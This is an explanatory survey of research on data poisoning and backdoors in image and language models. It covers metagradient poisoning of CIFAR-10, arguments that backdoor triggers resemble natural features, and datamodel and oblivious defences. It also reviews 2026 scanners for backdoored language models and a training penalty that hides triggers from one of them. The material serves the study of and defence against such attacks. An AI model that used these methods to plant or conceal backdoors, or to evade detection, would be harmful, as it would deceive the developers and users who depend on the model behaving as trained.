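### Why training has to be smooth

A gradient is useful only if it stays roughly accurate after a small step. For standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally not useful. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) identifies one cause in a common update rule that takes the square root of a running quantity, because the slope of a square root grows without limit as the quantity approaches zero.

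Engstrom and colleagues devised a test for what they call metasmoothness. They trained a network three times: on the original data, on data with a small random change, and on data with twice that change. If both halves of the change moved the parameters in the same directions, the training procedure counted as smooth. They then looked for ways to make training smoother, such as replacing operations that take the maximum of several values with operations that take the average, because the slope of a maximum changes abruptly when a different value becomes the largest. The smoothest procedures were nearly as accurate as the best ones, and metagradients worked much better on them.

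### The 2025 poisoning result

The experiment used 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for training, 10,000 for measuring the damage during the attack and 10,000 for the final test. The attacker could alter 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%. Starting from ordinary pictures, the researchers repeatedly trained a network, computed the metagradient and changed the images in the direction that increased the loss. They could also change the labels. The poisoned examples only had to be valid images and labels, so they did not have to look natural.

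Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on the unaltered data. The researchers trained each new network from a random start on reshuffled data, so the damage did not depend on a single run.

The best earlier method, GradCancel, lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same restriction. It finds a set of parameters that performs badly, then creates poisoned data for which those parameters minimise the training loss. Training may not reach those parameters, whereas a metagradient follows the steps that training takes. GradCancel's developers had reported a larger drop. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own requirement that poisoned images have colour values within the normal range.

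A real attacker cannot make the victim use a smooth training procedure. Engstrom and colleagues therefore added the same poisoned images to the training set for a standard, non-smooth procedure, and accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This makes the result much more relevant to security, but the attacker in this experiment knows the training data and procedure, and the evidence comes from one small dataset and a short training run. The researchers also suggest that people could defensively poison material they publish online so that nobody can train on it without permission.

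### Later uses and limits of metagradients

Ilyas and Engstrom soon used the same calculation to predict how a particular model would have behaved without some of its training examples. Their method, described in *MAGIC* (2025), uses one metagradient to make a prediction for every possible selection of examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* describes these predictions as nearly perfect, but they still require smooth training. *MathaMAGICal* found in November 2026 that their validity depends on the training recipe, and that one quantity in the calculation grew too large for the computer to represent over a full run.

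Text poses another difficulty because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, as a pixel can. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) got around this by training a language model to write the data, using metagradients as the reward for each text. The model learned to rephrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2, a small language model, on them produced a QR code in a 21-by-21 patch of its weights. The QR code is harmless, but it shows how precisely ordinary-seeming training can shape a model. Thrush and colleagues note that the method could also instil undesirable properties.

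Approximations that need less computation have been less reliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) discusses Infusion, a poisoning method that edits existing training examples using estimates of their influence. Infusion reliably changes behaviour only in image models, and its effects in language models fade as training goes on.

Estimates for single examples, even accurate ones, can also be a poor guide to the strength of a set, because some examples duplicate each other's effect and others reinforce it. In *Pick Your Poison*, which Ilyas co-wrote, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the language model, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed and varied only which examples they used. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80% across three backdoor tasks, and adding up the estimated influence of each example predicted a set's strength poorly. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning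 Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a comparable spread in attacks on single test images, with some targets hard to attack despite a high average success rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the images they poisoned at random. If the choice matters as much for images as for text, their figures understate what a more selective attacker could achieve.

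## 2023: why a backdoor trigger can look like any other feature

Khaddaj and colleagues, a group of seven at MIT with Mądry as last author, argued in 2023 that a backdoor trigger should be treated as one more feature of the data, and that the 2018 method and SPECTRE were wrong to treat poisoned images as outliers. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears" or "contains a grey pixel near the corner". A network learns to use both the ears and the pixel because they help it predict the labels. A defender who assumes nothing about the clean data or the attack therefore cannot tell which features an attacker put there.

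### The missing description of clean data

Outlier detection comes from robust statistics, where most points follow a distribution of known shape and an adversary chooses the rest. If the clean points follow a bell curve, a statistician can calculate how many should lie more than five standard deviations from the centre and treat any excess as contamination. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. The bird class in an image dataset may contain a few dozen ostriches that look nothing like the sparrows, and no formula gives the number of ostriches a clean dataset should have.

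Khaddaj and colleagues support their argument with three demonstrations. In the first, they pasted generated pictures of hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the correct labels unchanged. The poisoned pictures show cats in hats, which are rare but plausible. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else.

The other two triggers work even though the training set contains no poisoned examples to find. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Yingqi Liu and others had found in 2019 that adding antlers to pictures from other CIFAR-10 classes makes networks more likely to label them "deer". The antlers are the more convincing example, because a frog with antlers is still a frog. The label "tennis ball" is not plainly wrong, since the altered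 photograph does contain one.

Inspecting the data more closely would not help distinguish a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature. Suppose one person collects genuine photographs of cats in hats and an attacker creates exactly the same files by editing. Any test that examines only the files must produce the same result for both datasets, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm.

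### Examples and theorems

Khaddaj and colleagues call triggers "fundamentally indistinguishable" from natural features, but they do not define this mathematically or prove it. Their argument and examples show that some triggers can be mistaken for natural features. A grey pixel at the same coordinates in 250 pictures may well not be mistaken for one, although a defender who finds it suspicious is already assuming something about what photographs normally look like.

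By contrast, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if certain cryptographic problems are hard, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even given the weights and training data. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training, not the data, and this proof covers two simple kinds of network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to a large class of deep networks, where even unlimited computing power would hardly help the defender. Neither proof applies to an attacker who can only supply training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably be detectable, and cited the 2018 spectral method as the reason.

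A year after the MIT paper, *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), by Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, considered detectors that must classify a dataset as clean or partly poisoned, whatever the clean data and the poison look like. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector does no better than chance against some attack. If the number is finite, the detector needs a training set that grows roughly with the square root of that number. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different pictures, so the training set would need about $10^{3699}$ of them.

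This holds even if the detector knows the exact distribution of clean data. An attacker can draw the poison from a small, randomly chosen part of what clean data could contain, which would still offer so many possibilities that no repetition would reveal the attack. Knowing what clean data looks like, which Khaddaj and colleagues say detection needs, is therefore not always enough, and the defender may also need to assume something about the attack. But the theorem does not require the poison to install a working backdoor. A real attacker has to make the network learn a trigger, which greatly restricts the choice of poison, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed in particular settings.

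### What existing defences assume

If every defence needs assumptions, each should fail when its assumptions are false. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four groups by the assumptions they make.

The 2018 method and SPECTRE assume latent separability, meaning a gap between the representations of clean and poisoned images, but an informed attacker can remove that gap. Other defences assume that the trigger has a certain form, usually that it is small. They search for a small change that makes the model assign many images to one class, so they can't find a trigger as large as a hat.

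ISPL, which Charles Jin, Melinda Sun and Martin Rinard proposed in 2021, relies on the assumption that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. That is reasonable for planes labelled "bird", but label-consistent attacks can break the assumption, because the network can still learn something about birds from a picture of a bird with a trigger on it.

The last group assumes that the features a model needs appear in more clean examples than an attacker can poison. A defender can then train separate models on separate parts of the dataset and combine their predictions by voting, so that a few poisoned examples affect only a few votes. This gives a mathematical guarantee, but many useful features in real datasets occur in only a handful of examples, and models trained on small parts of the data miss them. Extending the guarantee beyond a small number of poisoned examples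 therefore greatly reduces accuracy.

### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if adding one training example that contains it changes the model a lot. For example, a few extra pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve accuracy on that breed, while extra pictures with grass have very little effect.

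To make this precise, they measure a model's output on an example by its margin, the score it gives the labelled class minus the highest score it gives any other. Let g(k) be the average margin on examples that have the feature, after training on a random part of the dataset that contains exactly k other examples with it. The feature strength at k is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A successful backdoor must be strong for some number of poisoned examples between 0 and p. A model trained without poisoned examples does not give triggered images the target label, so g(0) is low. Training on all p of them makes the model give that label, so g(p) is high and g must rise in between. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's first.

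The method therefore looks for the most influential group of examples, regardless of where it came from. Natural features can also be very influential. All eight of the paper's experiments used poisoned datasets, so they do not show how much the method would harm a clean one. Pichler and colleagues observe that most work on detection has the same gap.

### Finding examples that support one another

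The defender cannot measure the trigger's strength directly without knowing which examples contain it. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this with datamodels, which several of the same researchers had introduced in 2022. A datamodel predicts a network's output on one example z by adding up weights, one for each training example that was included:

$$\text{expected margin on } z \;\approx\; \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

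S′ is the part of the dataset used for training. To find the weights, the researchers train many networks on random halves of the data, record each network's margin on z and fit the sum to these margins. A large positive weight means including example i makes the network more confident of z's label. Doing this for every z in CIFAR-10 gives a 50,000 by 50,000 table of weights.

The strength of any feature then follows from the table. For a group G of p examples that share the feature, it is approximately

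$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in G}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in G} w_{z,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin G} w_{z,i}\right)$$

A group's score is the average support its members give one another, minus the average support they get from images outside the group. A group of poisoned images should score high, because training on each one helps the network learn the trigger and so raises its confidence on the others. The defender looks for the group with the highest score.

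Finding the best group exactly is impractical, since a commercial solver took several days on even a simplified version. The researchers instead start with a random group and repeatedly swap a member for a non-member, making the swap that helps most each time, until no swap helps. They do this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120. Examples that often appear in the final groups get high scores, and appearing in a small group counts for more. The defender removes the highest-scoring 10% of the training set and trains a new network on the rest.

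### How much the guarantee promises

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group consists of exactly the poisoned examples if the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature found in p examples by a gap δ, where

$$\delta > 2pC\sqrt{\eta}\;n^{1/4}$$

Here η is the datamodels' mean squared error, n is the size of the training set and C is an unspecified constant. Strength depends only on training subsets with a particular number of poisoned examples. The fourth root comes from the worst case in the proof, in which the datamodels' errors are concentrated in those subsets.

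For CIFAR-10 with 1.5% poison, n is 50,000 and p is 750, so the factor multiplying C√η is 2 × 750 × 14.95, or about 22,400. Taken literally, the condition requires extremely accurate datamodels. It becomes somewhat less strict in light of the appendix, where the proof sums the gap over all p examples, although the assumption defines the gap as an average. Using the average cancels p and reduces the factor to about 30, but the condition is still hard to meet. If 750 poisoned examples raise the margin by 10 in total, each adds about 0.013 on average, so C√η would have to be below about 0.00045 even if no other feature had any strength.

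Another difficulty is that if any yes-or-no property counts as a feature, so does membership of a list of 749 poisoned images and one clean one. That feature is almost as strong as the trigger, which makes the gap δ tiny. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one would want to restrict which features are allowed, but they do not specify how. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

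### Eight experiments on CIFAR-10

For each experiment, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks at about 40 seconds each, which took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. They then compared defences by the share of triggered test images that the retrained network still classified correctly. Without a defence, the networks classified 86–87% of ordinary test images correctly, so a score in the mid-eighties on triggered images means the backdoor is almost gone.

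| Experiment | Attack | Poisoned | No defence | Spectral signatures | ISPL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 2 | Dirty-label | 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 3 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 49.6% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 | Dirty-label | 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| 5 | Label-consistent | 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
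| 6 | Label-consistent | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 7 | Label-consistent, unperturbed | 5% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| 8 | Label-consistent, unperturbed | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The percentages for the label-consistent attacks are probably percentages of the target class. A tenth of the whole training set would be every image in that class, and Turner and colleagues had found that poisoning all of them ruins accuracy on the class.

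The new method worked against every attack, but ISPL did slightly better in the first six experiments. The new method also lowered accuracy on clean images more, by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points, compared with less than one for ISPL. One reason may be that the new method discards thousands of clean images along with the poisoned ones.

It clearly beat ISPL only in experiments 7 and 8, and by a wide margin only in 8. Those attacks put the trigger on unperturbed pictures of the target class, which remain good training examples. ISPL's assumption rules out this case. Spectral signatures did well on the perturbed label-consistent attacks (experiments 5 and 6) and badly on three of the four dirty-label attacks. The researchers used their own reimplementation of this 2018 method.

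The new assumption at first failed in Experiment 2. Random halves of that dataset contained so much poison that the networks had already learned the trigger thoroughly. One more poisoned image changed nothing, so the trigger's strength at that point was close to zero. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with a score of 60.9%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. When the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead, the trigger's strength increased and the score rose to 99.3%.

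The repair works, but the researchers found the problem by using their knowledge of which images were poisoned. A real defender would not know this and would have to try several subset sizes, training a new set of networks for each. A successful backdoor must have high strength at some number of poisoned examples, but that may not be the number the defender tests.

### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

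Two years before the MIT paper, a group at Purdue and Rutgers tried to distinguish the two kinds of trigger because backdoor scanners kept raising false alarms over natural features. In *EX-RAY* (2021), Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a clean ImageNet model that misclassified 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another bird, when a patch showing a junco's eye and beak was added to the corner of the image. In one round of a backdoor-detection competition, a scanner set to look for large triggers could wrongly flag more than 400 of 552 clean models.

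EX-RAY checks whether a suspected trigger consists of the features that normally separate the two classes. It first looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between hummingbirds and juncos, make the network classify each bird as the other. It then does the same for hummingbirds with and without the suspected trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger counts as natural. This removed 78–100% of one scanner's false alarms but made it miss up to 30% more real backdoors.

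EX-RAY does not refute the later argument, because it needs clean samples of every class, and those supply the information about clean data that a defender must have according to the 2023 argument. The two groups also disagree about whether it matters that someone tampered with the model. Liu and colleagues think it does, since a user can work around natural weaknesses but should not use a malicious model at all. But an attacker can exploit a natural weakness just as they would a planted one, for example with a sticker of a junco's beak.

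### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. They start from an old trick for repairing faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, you can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, then use it to add the two results, which cancels u. The inputs to each of the three additions look random, so each addition goes wrong 15% of the time. The whole calculation therefore fails at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many repetitions is almost always right.

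To apply this to a model, the defender runs it on several random inputs that each look like ordinary data and works out the answer from the outputs, without ever running it on the input that an attacker may have prepared. This works only if the outputs determine the answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that their methods work if the true labels are close to a simple rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a small decision tree. They assume nothing about the model or the backdoor, but their assumption about the labels is strong, and nobody has shown that labels of photographs satisfy it. They also show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data.

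### Language models in 2026

The same difficulty has reappeared in language models, where the trigger is usually a word or phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They gave the defender the weights and a description of the harmful behaviour, but no training data. None of the methods they tried reliably found every backdoor. Searches that used gradients to construct a suspicious prompt never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals. Trying out single tokens did recover triggers wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the trigger among the roughly 24,000 candidates.

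In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues make essentially the 2023 argument, applied to text. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, the model answers in Spanish. The phrase switches on a behaviour, as a trigger does, and models contain countless others like it. The researchers conclude that a defender has to know which behaviour to look for.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft dropped that requirement by assuming that the model has memorised some of its poisoned training examples, as they observe models tend to do. Their scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, collects what it generates under 510 settings and looks for recurring strings. A backdoored model processes its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the scanner then tests whether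 the model processes any of these strings that way. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, and AI News reports no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner is designed for fixed phrases, and a trigger that depends on context would be harder to reconstruct.

A scanner can also find phrases related to the trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked a cluster of phrases about deployment highest, which would give an investigator a good lead but not proof, since none of the phrases set off the backdoor.

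Khilar compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions, without running the suspect model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top candidate was a word or word fragment from the trigger. But an attacker who knew the method could add a penalty during training that completely hid the trigger from this comparison, without reducing attack success or ordinary accuracy.

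A backdoor trigger can be a rule with many possible instances, such as a writing style. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker cannot make such a rule as hard to work out as a cryptographic key if it reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The model learned the rule by training on those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. This does not undermine the 2023 argument, because Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples and knows which of them contain the trigger.
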